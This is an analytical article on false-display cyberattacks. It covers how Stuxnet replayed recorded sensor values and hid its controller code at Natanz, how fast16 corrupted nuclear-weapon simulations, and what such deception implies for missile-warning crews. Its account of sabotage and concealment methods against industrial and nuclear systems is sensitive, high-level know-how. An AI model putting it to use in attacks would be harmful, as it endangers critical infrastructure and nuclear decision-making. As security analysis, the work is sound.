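# Stuxnet and false displays: what the deception of Iran's centrifuge operators implies for nuclear warning crews

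## What is a false-display attack, and who could be deceived by one?

Operators at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz watched screens that showed the gas pressure at each stage of the process and a coloured dot for each centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. Stuxnet, malware that antivirus companies first recognised in 2010, contained code to raise that pressure while the screens kept showing ordinary readings. The control-system specialist Ralph Langner (2013) worked this out from the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. The code shows what the attackers intended, but how much damage they did with it is less clear.

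A false display is a screen, gauge or report that shows operators a situation that does not exist. Ordinary faults, such as a stuck needle, can cause one. In a false-display attack, somebody deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the people in charge see the wrong thing and act, or fail to act, because of it. The nearest established term is "manipulation of view". MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, covers cases in which a process is in a very different state from the reported one. It includes the possibility that operators who trust the false picture will themselves issue the commands that do the harm.

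A blank screen is in some ways a milder problem than a false display, which gives operators no hint that they have lost the real information. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer shut down a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio for five hours, according to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The operators lost sight of important information about the reactor core, but they could hardly fail to notice the loss.

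### From the machine to the person

The path of a single reading, such as the gas pressure in a group of centrifuges, shows where the falsehood can enter. A sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and other equipment. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, a target value that engineers have chosen, and opens a valve if the pressure is too high. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this loop of sensor, controller and actuator in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. The loop runs continuously, usually without human intervention, and each cycle lasts from milliseconds to minutes.

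Operators monitor and control a plant through software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A central server reads the latest values from the controllers at fixed intervals, every five or 60 seconds in NIST's example. It stores the values, checks them against permitted ranges and raises an alarm when one is out of range. Another program displays the results on a screen for the operators.

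As Langner explains, SCADA software reads the controller's memory rather than the valve or the motor directly, and the controller has to keep that memory up to date. Everything downstream uses whatever number is stored there as the pressure, even if it is wrong.

An intruder can falsify the reading at any of these steps. Changing a sensor's calibration can make it report high pressure as normal. Hostile code in the controller can replace the incoming values. If the replacements are genuine earlier readings, this is a replay attack, and Stuxnet's version used a 21-second loop. On the network between the controller and the control room, an intruder can send false reports under the name of a real device. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) gives the example of the Maroochy water breach, in which the attacker used a two-way radio to send false data to pumping stations and the central computer.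 An intruder on the server can overwrite stored values, and one in the display software can make it show a figure it never received. Any of these methods can deceive an operator who believes the screen.

Suppose the true pressure is 9 and the screen shows 5. A miscalibrated sensor, a controller replaying old data, a forged message, or an altered entry on the server would each produce that reading. A healthy plant in which the pressure really is 5 would produce it too. Because the number is the same in every case, the operator cannot tell from that number alone whether something upstream is false, let alone at which step.

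A second screen does not help if the same controller feeds both, and neither does an alarm that relies on the same data, although operators count on alarms when they are not watching the screens. At Natanz the replayed values would have gone to any alarm software as well as to the screens, and the plant's own control program kept running on them, so the attack deceived the automatic protection as well as the people. NIST notes that SCADA systems usually have plenty of redundancy, but that it may not be enough against a malicious attack. Redundancy protects against parts that fail separately, but an intruder targets what those parts share. This causes a common-mode failure, in which one fault or intrusion corrupts several supposedly separate channels at once. Operators need an independent channel, meaning a second source of information that shares no sensor, software or network with the first.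 A mechanical gauge on the pipe would work if someone checked it in person.

### Concealment and fabrication

A false display either conceals a harmful event by showing normal conditions, so its victims do nothing, or fabricates an event, so they respond to something that isn't happening.

Natanz is the standard industrial case of concealment. Industroyer, malware for attacking electricity grids, is an example of fabrication. It could send a status code that the target systems read as an out-of-range measurement. According to MITRE, this misled operators about the state of their protective relays, which cut the current when a fault occurs. One attack can use both forms, for example by inventing errors in one part of a plant to draw attention away from the real trouble in another.

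For missile warning, the examples are hypothetical. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe a night during a crisis with Russia when screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America, show warnings of many incoming missiles. The president and his aides know that somebody may have fabricated the warnings, but they don't have time to find out. A footnote in the study describes the alternative, in which an adversary disrupts the warning system to mask a real nuclear strike. This would be concealment in the strict sense only if the consoles still looked normal, because a warning system that goes dark in a crisis is itself alarming.

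The two authors think a state is more likely to try to mask a real attack, while a non-state group or third party is the more plausible source of a fake one. They do not explain why, but there are plausible reasons. A government about to strike first would want to keep its victim from noticing. A government that faked its own missile attack on a nuclear power would risk a real one in return, whereas a third party might be content to see two other states fight.

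The two forms also differ in how long the deception must last. Concealment has to last as long as the harm takes, and at a plant, broken machines and lost output accumulate as evidence in the meantime. Fabrication has to last only until somebody acts on it. With missiles, either kind of deception is exposed within about half an hour, because warheads arrive or they don't, but that is too late if a leader has already launched in response to an attack that never happened.

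### Two jobs with one name

"Nuclear operators" can mean the people who run enrichment plants and reactors, or the military crews who watch for missile attack. Plant operators control the equipment they monitor. If an operator distrusts a pressure reading, he can close a valve, shut the process down, or send a colleague into the hall to look and listen. Stopping the plant costs money and reduces output, but it is usually a safe response to doubt.

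A missile-warning crew controls nothing that it sees. Its consoles belong to what NIST calls a monitoring system, in which the sensors have no direct connection to any machinery and a person analyses their output. NIST's example is an alarm on a door that someone has forced open, which security staff then go and investigate. A missile-warning crew cannot send anyone to look, because the object, if there is one, is thousands of miles away and above the atmosphere. The crew can only give a judgement for others to act on. It has no safe answer comparable to shutting down a plant, since a wrong "yes" could start a nuclear war and a wrong "no" could leave a country's leaders unaware that one has begun.

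### The warning chain and its clock

Nuclear warning crews work within the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which warns of attack, informs leaders and carries their orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The clearest public account of how it warns of attack comes from an instruction that US Strategic Command issued in 2011 and released, with redactions, in 2018. Newer rules may have replaced that instruction, which Peter Hayes examines in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026).

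Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust and send the data to a ground station in Colorado, which merges it into an event report. Large radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England look for the missile itself. At NORAD, a crew compares the reports, works out what kind of attack they might indicate and makes a recommendation to the commander, who has to say whether the threat is genuine. Meanwhile, the command centres confer, first about an event and then, if it looks serious, about a threat. The president then receives an assessment.

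The instruction divides the work into detection (picking out a launch against a background that includes aurora and solar glare), discrimination (deciding whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States) and notification. Crews can tune the system to produce more or fewer false reports, but according to the instruction "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". So a warning crew, unlike the operators at Natanz, expects some of what it sees to be wrong. Warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous, while crews warning regional forces about short-range missiles accept more false reports in exchange for speed, even though both missions use the same satellites. Software does part of the sorting, but Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that people still have to interpret what comes in.

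The warning chain resembles the plant's on a larger scale, with similar points of entry. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer mention tampering with infrared sensors somewhere in the supply chain, and false alerts that travel through the warning computers. The warning chain is worse in one respect, because it continues past the person at the console. Officers on the conference hear the crew's summary, and the president hears a summary of that. Each step takes people further from the raw data, meaning sensor output before software has filtered, fused or summarised it. As a backup, sensor sites can read their data aloud to the warning centre in a set format, but the rule Hayes quotes applies when data lines or central computers are out of action. A false display would not trigger the backup, because everything would appear to be working.

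The main safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile warning with what the Congressional Research Service calls "two independent information sources using different physical principles", usually infrared satellites and radar. Whatever causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. For example, sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. This is a very good test for natural false alarms, but it protects against an intruder only to the extent that the two streams of data stay separate after they leave the sensors, and the warning system exists in part to combine them.

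All of this has to happen fast. A missile from Russia takes roughly thirty minutes to reach the continental United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. One from a submarine close to the coast takes about fifteen, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether a warning is real, Ideastream Public Media (2017) reported in a broadcast with the former launch officer Bruce Blair. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces think the president would then have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Iran's engineers had much longer, since a version of Stuxnet existed by 2007, three years before anyone identified the malware.

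American procedures are the best documented, but crews in other countries are also at risk. China now has large warning radars and infrared satellites, according to a Pentagon assessment cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, and it wants to be able to launch a counterstrike before the first warheads land.

No public record shows a Stuxnet-style attack on any country's nuclear warning system. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote in September 2018 that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on any nuclear weapons system. The Congressional Research Service's January 2026 primer covers Congress's concerns about cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and the yearly resilience checks that the law now requires, but it mentions no actual case. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that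 no attack has happened. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the political scientist Jon Lindsay points out that an attacker who reveals an intrusion loses it, because the victim will fix the vulnerability. Victims also have their own reasons to keep quiet. Lindsay's closest example is a reported Israeli operation that disabled Syria's conventional air defences during a raid in 2007. He also insists that getting into NC3 remotely and controlling it unnoticed would be extraordinarily hard.

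The concern about warning crews therefore rests on precedent. At Natanz, a closely guarded nuclear site, attackers intercepted sensor readings before they reached the operators. A warning crew could be deceived in the same way only if its system were open to the same kind of access and the crew had no independent channel it could use within three minutes.

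## What did Stuxnet show the operators at Natanz, and how?

Stuxnet contained two separate attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz. The first, the overpressure attack, trapped gas inside the machines and fed a recording of normal readings to the control room. The later rotor-speed attack made the centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly. It could rely on a much simpler deception, a number in the controller's memory that had stopped changing. Popular accounts usually merge the two attacks and describe operators watching the recording while the centrifuges race out of control.

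### A plant built around breakdowns

Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, is based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. According to Langner, Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably but could build centrifuges faster than they broke. Iran therefore needed a plant that could keep working while individual machines failed.

Pipes linked the centrifuges into groups of 164, called cascades, each with 15 stages. Uranium hexafluoride gas entered at stage ten, and the enriched product left at one end and the depleted remainder at the other. When a vibration sensor detected a problem in a centrifuge, the Cascade Protection System closed three valves to isolate it, and the centrifuge's dot on the operators' screen changed from green to grey. Maintenance staff could then replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running.

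If several centrifuges in one stage shut down before anyone could replace them, the gas pressure in that stage rose. These machines work close to a vacuum, and extra gas stresses the rotor, the spinning tube inside. So Iran fitted every stage with an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a set point.

Grey dots were routine, and Iran made no effort to hide them. An official press photograph from President Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit shows a control-room screen with two grey dots, each marking a centrifuge that was out of action.

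### The overpressure attack and its 21-second loop

Somebody submitted the oldest known version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Two teams, Langner's and one at the security company Symantec, later reconstructed the attack from the code, and they agree on most of the steps. The Symantec team published its results in *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues).

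The target was the S7-417, a large Siemens controller that ran the protection system for up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The malicious code placed itself between the electrical signals and the plant's own program. Most of the time it passed the signals through unchanged and waited for the plant to settle. McDonald and colleagues list the conditions it waited for, including that at least one cascade had run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297, and that most of the pressures were within their expected range. Meeting the conditions could take about a month. They presumably served the deception as well as the damage, since a recording from a start-up or a disturbance would not have passed for normal operation later.

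The code then took 21 snapshots of the incoming signals, one second apart, and played them back in a loop. Both analyses give the length of the recording as 21 seconds, though some retellings give it as 21 days, perhaps because of the weeks of waiting. Commands from the plant's own program no longer reached the valves.

While this false display ran, the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. It shut off every machine in the two stages at each end and none in the feed stage, so gas kept coming in and had no way out. The recording covered incoming signals in general, which would include valve states, so the 110 centrifuges probably still appeared on the screen as green dots.

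The code allowed up to about two hours for the pressure near the feed stage to climb to more than five times its expected value. In two hours, a 21-second recording repeats more than 340 times, which leaves a pattern in the data, but a person glancing at a screen would be unlikely to spot it. During the last seven minutes of the final phase, which lasted about ten minutes, the replay continued while the code blocked any attempt to change the equipment's settings, so a suspicious operator could not have moved a valve from the control room.

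Some of the false values may not have come from the 21 seconds. McDonald and colleagues found that the code took separate pressure readings to use in the replay. If it could not get a good reading, it used figures its programmers had written in beforehand.

The replay did not affect the exhaust valves, because each had its own small pressure controller that took readings from a pressure sensor rather than from the main controller's recorded inputs. Given accurate readings, these controllers would have opened the valves and let the gas escape. Langner thinks the attackers prevented this by corrupting the sensors' calibration, so that the controllers would treat any pressure, however high, as normal. He presents this as an assumption, with "some uncertainty left". The attackers would have needed to do the same to the sensors at the cascade's inlet and outlets, where true readings would have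 set off an alarm and automatically shut the feed valves.

The pressure controllers have small displays of their own, which an operator could have compared with the control-room screen. If Langner is right, that check would have failed too. The displays would probably have agreed, because the same intrusion had corrupted both.

The teams disagree about the valves and the purpose of the attack. Langner says the exhaust valves stay shut throughout, while McDonald and colleagues say that towards the end the code opens most of the valves that serve whole stages. They also think the attackers wanted serious damage, since the gas could turn solid at five times the normal pressure. Langner points out that solid gas would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and led Iran's engineers to the cause fairly easily. He infers from how closely the code monitored the machines that the attackers meant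 to stop short of that and wear out the rotors, so that they would break early but not necessarily during an attack. If he is right, the deception is harder to uncover, because a rotor might fail days or weeks later, when the screens were accurate again, and nobody would have reason to connect the failure with the earlier false display.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether the overpressure attack ever worked at Natanz. Langner calls it so over-engineered that a small change in the plant's configuration could have left it with no effect. Analysts at first disagreed about whether the code was usable. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011, studied a later version of the malware and concluded that its valve-closing code was unfinished and never ran. Langner (2011) found it implausible that the attackers had deliberately disabled the code, but he conceded that he did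 not know whether it had run at Natanz. The 2007 sample largely resolved this disagreement, because it contains the complete attack, which the attackers had left dormant in later versions. The 21-second loop therefore existed in working code, but no public evidence shows that an operator ever saw it.

### The rotor-speed attack and stale values

In 2009 the attackers changed their method. Newer versions of Stuxnet targeted a smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, which set the speed of the 164 motors in a cascade. An IR-1 normally spins at 63,000 revolutions per minute. According to Langner, the malicious code raised this to 84,600 for fifteen minutes and then returned the cascade to normal. About a month later it commanded a speed of 120, almost a standstill, and then brought the cascade back up, which took fifty minutes in all. The two steps continued to alternate, about a month apart.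 Excessive speed can burst a rotor. A rotor also vibrates, and may crack, when it passes through certain critical speeds while speeding up or slowing down.

The code ordered these speeds, but the centrifuges may not have reached them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, calculated that the higher speed is about the most the IR-1's aluminium rotor can withstand. They doubted that the motors could reach that speed in fifteen minutes, and thought the centrifuges might slow so gradually that they lost less than a fifth of their speed before the attack ended.

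While this went on, the malicious code suspended the plant's own program. Langner explains that nothing then updated the controller memory that SCADA software reads, so the last speed from before the attack stayed there. Any screen that used this value would have gone on showing a normal speed, although nobody had recorded or forged anything. Langner had noted in an earlier article, *How to Hijack a Controller* (2011), that the attackers did not need to alter the readings, because the program that would have acted on them was no longer in control.

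A stale value is a real reading that was correct when the sensor took it but has not been updated since. Operators expected rotor speed to stay constant, so a frozen figure looked right. Pressure at Natanz fluctuated, and operators watched it for trends, so they might have noticed a figure that froze for two hours. That may be why the overpressure attack needed a recording, which included small natural fluctuations. Stale values also occur without an attacker, when a program hangs or a data link fails and the display keeps the last number it received.

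Symantec and Langner agree that the malicious code halted the plant's own program, and their figures for the speeds match, but they disagree about the display. Symantec's dossier says Stuxnet recorded the earlier motor frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software, during the attack. Langner calls the belief that the rotor-speed attack used a replay the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

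The two accounts partly concern different computers. Langner's evidence comes from the controller, where he finds no replay in the rotor-speed code. He says the method from the overpressure attack would not have worked on the smaller model of controller. Symantec places the playback on the Windows computer, in a file that stood between WinCC and the controller, which Langner's argument does not rule out. If both are right, the Windows computer was playing back normal speeds in place of values that the controller had already frozen at normal. Either way, an operator would have seen normal speeds, but they did not come from the 21-second loop of sensor signals.

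The popular version appears in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a *New York Times* article in which unnamed officials described Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli operation. In this account, the centrifuges begin "spinning out of control" in 2008, and the code, after recording normal operations for weeks, sends the control room signals that all is well. However, the speed-changing code that analysts have recovered dates from 2009, and the one older version they have found attacks valves. Sanger's sources may have blended the two attacks, or there may have been an earlier attack on rotor speed, since McDonald and colleagues note that some versions of Stuxnet have never been found.

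It is unclear whether anyone at Natanz was watching rotor speed. Langner examined photographs and video of the control rooms and found no WinCC screen, although there may have been one on a panel inside the cascade hall. The screens he could identify belonged to the Cascade Protection System, which the rotor-speed attack did not affect. If rotors broke, those screens would have correctly shown dots turning grey and pressure rising in the affected stages, but given no sign of the cause.

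Alerts on the frequency converters, the power supplies that set each motor's speed, might have revealed the cause, but Albright and colleagues report that the code switched them off. Symantec adds that the code suspended a part of the controller's program that normally runs every tenth of a second and may have handled emergencies. If that part contained the plant's shutdown routine, operators who realised that something was wrong could not have used it to stop the machines safely. They might still have protected the centrifuges by emptying the gas out of them. Symantec's researchers told Albright and colleagues that they had found nothing to stop the plant from doing this.

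### What engineers saw when they inspected the controllers

An engineer with doubts about the readings might have gone to look at the program inside the controller. Stuxnet falsified that view as well.

Engineers write and check controller programs on an ordinary Windows computer, usually a laptop. One file in Siemens's software handles communication between that computer and the controller, and Stuxnet replaced it with its own version. According to Symantec, the replacement passed most requests through unchanged. If an engineer asked to see a part of the program that Stuxnet had altered, the file returned a clean copy. If he asked for a list of everything on the controller, it left out the malicious parts. If he loaded a fresh version of the main program, a sensible thing to try on a misbehaving controller, it added the malicious code during the transfer.

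This second false display misrepresented the equipment that produced the false readings about the plant on the operators' screens. It was aimed at the people whose job was to find out why things were going wrong. An engineer could reasonably have compared the program on the controller with the one on file, found no difference, and gone back to looking for bad bearings.

The trick worked only on an infected computer, though. Symantec notes that an engineer with a clean one could recognise an infected controller by looking at the altered parts of its program. Langner thinks that a thorough study of the traffic between the SCADA software and the controllers would have exposed the attack within hours, because every five seconds an infected WinCC computer requested data that had no legitimate reason to be on the controllers. A clean laptop would have given the engineers a cheap, independent channel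 for checking the controllers. But they would first have had to suspect the laptop they were using, and in a plant full of unreliable centrifuges, many other explanations were more plausible.

### What people in the plant could still notice

Stuxnet could not hide the sound of the centrifuges. Langner argues that staff who had taken off their protective headsets should have been able to hear 164 centrifuges, or several times that number, slow from full speed to almost nothing and speed up again. If the centrifuges slowed as gradually as Albright and colleagues estimate, the pitch would have changed much less than Langner implies. Someone would also have had to be in the hall during the speed changes, which lasted fifteen or fifty minutes.

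According to Symantec's timings, the code waited about 27 days between attacks, so a cascade was under attack for a little over an hour in every 54 days, or less than a tenth of one per cent of the time. An engineer who checked the speed display against an independent instrument between attacks would have found it accurate, and might have trusted it more afterwards.

Staff could see the broken centrifuges but had no reason to blame an attack. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant, told Albright and colleagues that as many as ten per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. One of the attack's planners told Sanger that they expected the Iranians to "blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". Sanger's sources also said that no two attacks were exactly alike, which would have made it harder to find a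 pattern. Langner estimates that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went into hiding it. He thinks its makers kept it weak on purpose, to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers feel that they could not master their own control systems.

The deception seems to have had some success. In *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats*, an interview about his book, Sanger (2012) said that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing. According to his newspaper article, when a few machines failed, the Iranians would shut down a whole group of 164 to look for sabotage, and managers dismissed staff. IAEA cameras showed workers carting away centrifuges that had seemed to be running well.

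Sanger reports a story that circulated at the IAEA that the Iranians eventually distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. If the story is true, these observers gave the control room a basic source of information independent of its displays. They could have caught a false report about whether a machine was running, but they could not have seen the pressure inside a sealed steel pipe.

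Much of this comes from officials who ran the operation. Their account of Iranian confusion is plausible, and they say some of it rests on intercepted communications, but they were pleased with the operation and had every reason to present it as a success.

### How much damage did Stuxnet do?

The usual figure of about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who concluded from the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, presumably because they had broken. In November 2009 Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at the plant. By the following February, workers had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, module A26. At the normal failure rate, a plant of that size would lose roughly 870 centrifuges in a year, so Iran seems to have lost more than a year's worth in a few months.

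There is good evidence that Stuxnet's developers had these machines in mind. After slowing the motors, the code returns them to 1,064 hertz. In 2008, before outsiders knew of Stuxnet, a government official told the institute that this was the IR-1's nominal frequency.

This evidence identifies the target but does not establish what broke the machines. Albright and colleagues could not rule out that module A26 had received a batch of badly made centrifuges, although that would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. They also could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet checked for before it attacked. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during the same months that the centrifuges disappeared. They concluded that Stuxnet was a "reasonable explanation". Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems for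 "a limited number of our centrifuges", without naming Stuxnet.

Sanger's article also reports that nearly 1,000 centrifuges went down, but in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the malware became public. Either Iran lost about 1,000 machines twice, or one of the dates is wrong. Albright and colleagues' date is safer to rely on because the inspectors' counts support it.

Other analysts think Stuxnet achieved little. Langner warns that nobody knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems in the IAEA's 2009 reports could in theory have had a different cause. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran on balance. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in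 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes Lindsay's view that Stuxnet caused a temporary slow-down at best. According to Sanger, the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years.

A growing stockpile does not rule out a delay, since it might have grown faster without the attack. But if even the number of broken centrifuges is in doubt, nobody can say how many broke because a false display kept an operator from intervening. A display of the true rotor speed would have helped only if someone had been watching it and reacted within fifteen minutes.

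### How outsiders found it

Iranian officials said afterwards that their own vigilance had caught the virus, but Albright and colleagues could not establish when Iran learned that the plant might be under attack. The documented discovery began on 17 June 2010, when Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, read an e-mail about a customer's computer in Iran that kept shutting down and restarting (Zetter 2011). VirusBlokAda reported the malware, and larger companies began investigating it in July. By the end of September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent in Iran.

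Officials told Sanger that a programming error let the malware escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer after he connected the computer to the centrifuge controls. Langner considers this technically impossible, because an infected controller held only the attack code and none of the parts that spread it. He thinks contractors who worked at Natanz carried the malware to their other clients on their laptops. In either case, the malware was discovered because its newer versions could copy themselves between Windows computers, using security holes that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The first version looked much like an ordinary Siemens project file and went unrecognised for more than five years.

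Analysts outside the plant worked out the false displays from Stuxnet's code. Symantec reported in August 2010 that Stuxnet could hide its changes to a controller. Langner published his finding about the recorded sensor values on 15 November, five months after Ulasen read about the restarting computer. He could do this because the attackers had left the dormant overpressure code in the newer versions, which he calls poor operational security. He thinks the original might never have been discovered without those newer versions.

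## Have other cyber operations hidden damage from the people in charge?

A few have tried to, but most attackers who reached industrial equipment either cut off the operators' view of it or made no effort to hide what they were doing. The closest parallel to Stuxnet is fast16, sabotage software from about 2005 that made engineers' simulations give wrong answers. As with Stuxnet, outsiders worked out what it did by reading the code, but they published their findings about twenty years after it was written.

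### fast16: the same wrong answer on every machine

SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, disclosed the malware in *fast16* in April 2026. It had two main parts. One spread copies across a network of Windows computers. The other sat between each computer's disk and its memory. When a user opened one of a few particular programs, it altered some of the program's instructions as they loaded. The program still ran, but some of its results were wrong.

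SentinelOne turned the malware's 101 matching rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period to find out which programs the attackers were targeting. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and these were specialist tools for precise calculation in fields such as civil engineering and physics. One candidate was LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified a second target, a similar program called AUTODYN.

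Symantec also found that two of the malware's three tampering routines acted only if the user had chosen a mathematical model of high explosives. The malware also waited until the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium's density is normally about 19, and according to Symantec it can pass 30 only under the shock of an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a uranium core. The malware therefore ignored simulations of car crashes, and an engineer who tested the software on a textbook problem would have found nothing wrong.

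Past the threshold, the errors could grow gradually, which would make them easier to believe than a sudden drop. One routine multiplied the calculated stress in the metal by a factor that fell from 100 per cent at a density of 30 to one per cent at a density of 60. If the factor fell in a straight line, as Symantec's description implies, the stress figure would be about three per cent too low at a density of 31 and ten per cent too low at 33.

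An engineer who doubts a calculation usually runs it again, preferably on another machine. This works well against random faults. If a random glitch spoils one calculation in a hundred, two machines will both go wrong about once in ten thousand runs, and hardly ever by the same amount. Matching answers are therefore strong evidence that both are right. But two machines infected with fast16 would agree whether the answer was right or wrong, so matching answers were no evidence of accuracy. In the terms used for Natanz, this is a common-mode failure. SentinelOne notes that a check on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage, but that the malware's ability to spread made this less likely. It tended to infect the computers an engineer would use for the second run.

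Symantec found code tailored to up to ten builds of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, so an engineer who went back to an older version or switched from one program to the other could still have got a false result.

fast16 did not install itself on computers that had any of 18 security products, and its makers built it to stay within the local network. A computer running one of those products, or one at another institute, would have stayed uninfected and given the right answer. But to notice the error, somebody would have had to compare the results and decide which computer to believe.

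### What the fast16 code leaves open

The code shows that somebody wanted to corrupt simulations of uranium under explosive compression, but not who wrote it, whose simulations it corrupted or how the victims interpreted the results.

The best clue to who wrote fast16 is a list of file names that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017, along with hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). NSA operators used the list to check which software on a hacked computer they should leave alone, to avoid clashes with other governments' operations. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on", so somebody at the NSA knew of the file and did not want colleagues to interfere with it. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* concludes that the United States, Israel or another ally probably created it. That is reasonable,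 but the NSA could have recognised an ally's software without having written it, and the list does not identify the ally.

Iran is the most likely target. The first argument for this was largely about timing. Reversemode's *Inside fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026), an independent analysis from the days after the disclosure, observed that Iran was probably working on its IR-1 centrifuges around 2005. Symantec's finding about uranium strengthened the case for Iran, but pointed to work on bombs rather than centrifuges. Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran, though David Albright, the expert it quotes, says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. American intelligence also concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, which complicates the case. Albright believes that some research continued on a much smaller scale, with computer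 simulations and no physical tests. If so, the engineers had no experiments to check the simulations against, and fast16 had corrupted their only source of evidence.

Accounts of its effect are not quite consistent. Zero Day, which interviewed two of Symantec's researchers, reports that the false figures made the pressure in the uranium look too low for a nuclear explosion, so that engineers would think a working design had failed. In Symantec's own test, the tampering made the simulated uranium compress more than it should have. That is consistent with the program underestimating the metal's resistance to compression, and on its own it could make a design look better than it was. Symantec's post leaves open whether users saw a false failure, a false success or just anomalies.

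The deception was a fabrication if fast16 showed a failure when a test had gone well, and a concealment if it showed a success despite a flaw in the design. Either could waste years, but engineers are likely to investigate a failure and may well stop investigating after a success.

The engineers may have noticed something. Albright told Zero Day that changes of one to five per cent would probably not have looked unusual on a graph. But with the straight-line factor described above, the error would exceed five per cent at a density of about 31.5. Symantec adds that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because fast16 altered some figures and left related ones alone. Code for an older version of the software also appears after code for a newer one, which hints that users noticed a problem. Perhaps they blamed an update for their strange results and went back to the previous release,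 and the attackers then added support for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and there would be other explanations if the attackers did not add the code strictly in order.

If the guess is right, the people being deceived knew something was wrong but looked in the wrong place. Albright doubts the false results ever reached a real device, and thinks the damage was lost time and low morale. No public evidence identifies an infected computer or an engineer who acted on a false result.

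### What operators can see during an attack

fast16 falsified calculations rather than readings from a plant, but it comes closest to what MITRE's catalogue calls manipulation of view, in which the picture stays up and is wrong. The catalogue has two neighbouring entries for attacks that take the picture away. Denial of view is temporary, and operators can see again once the interference stops. Loss of view lasts until somebody goes to the equipment and restarts or repairs it.

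An attack can also leave the displays accurate, so that operators watch the damage as it happens. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. At one of them, Zetter reported a few months later, an operator saw his cursor move by itself and begin to disconnect substations. He grabbed the mouse, but it did nothing, and then the computer logged him out. His screen had correctly shown that the breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect power lines, were opening.

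The attackers then cut off the operators' view of the grid. They erased control computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. They also flooded a call centre with bogus calls to keep customers from reporting that their lights were out, which blocked a crude but independent source of information. At most, the attackers hid the extent of the blackout, since nobody in the control room could have thought that all was well.

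Attackers who want to frighten people or send a political message want the victim to know about the attack, so a false display of normal readings would defeat their purpose. In November 2023, people working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards under the name CyberAv3ngers broke into Israeli-made PLCs at water utilities and other sites in several countries. The FBI reported that they left an image on the equipment that began "You have been hacked, down with Israel".

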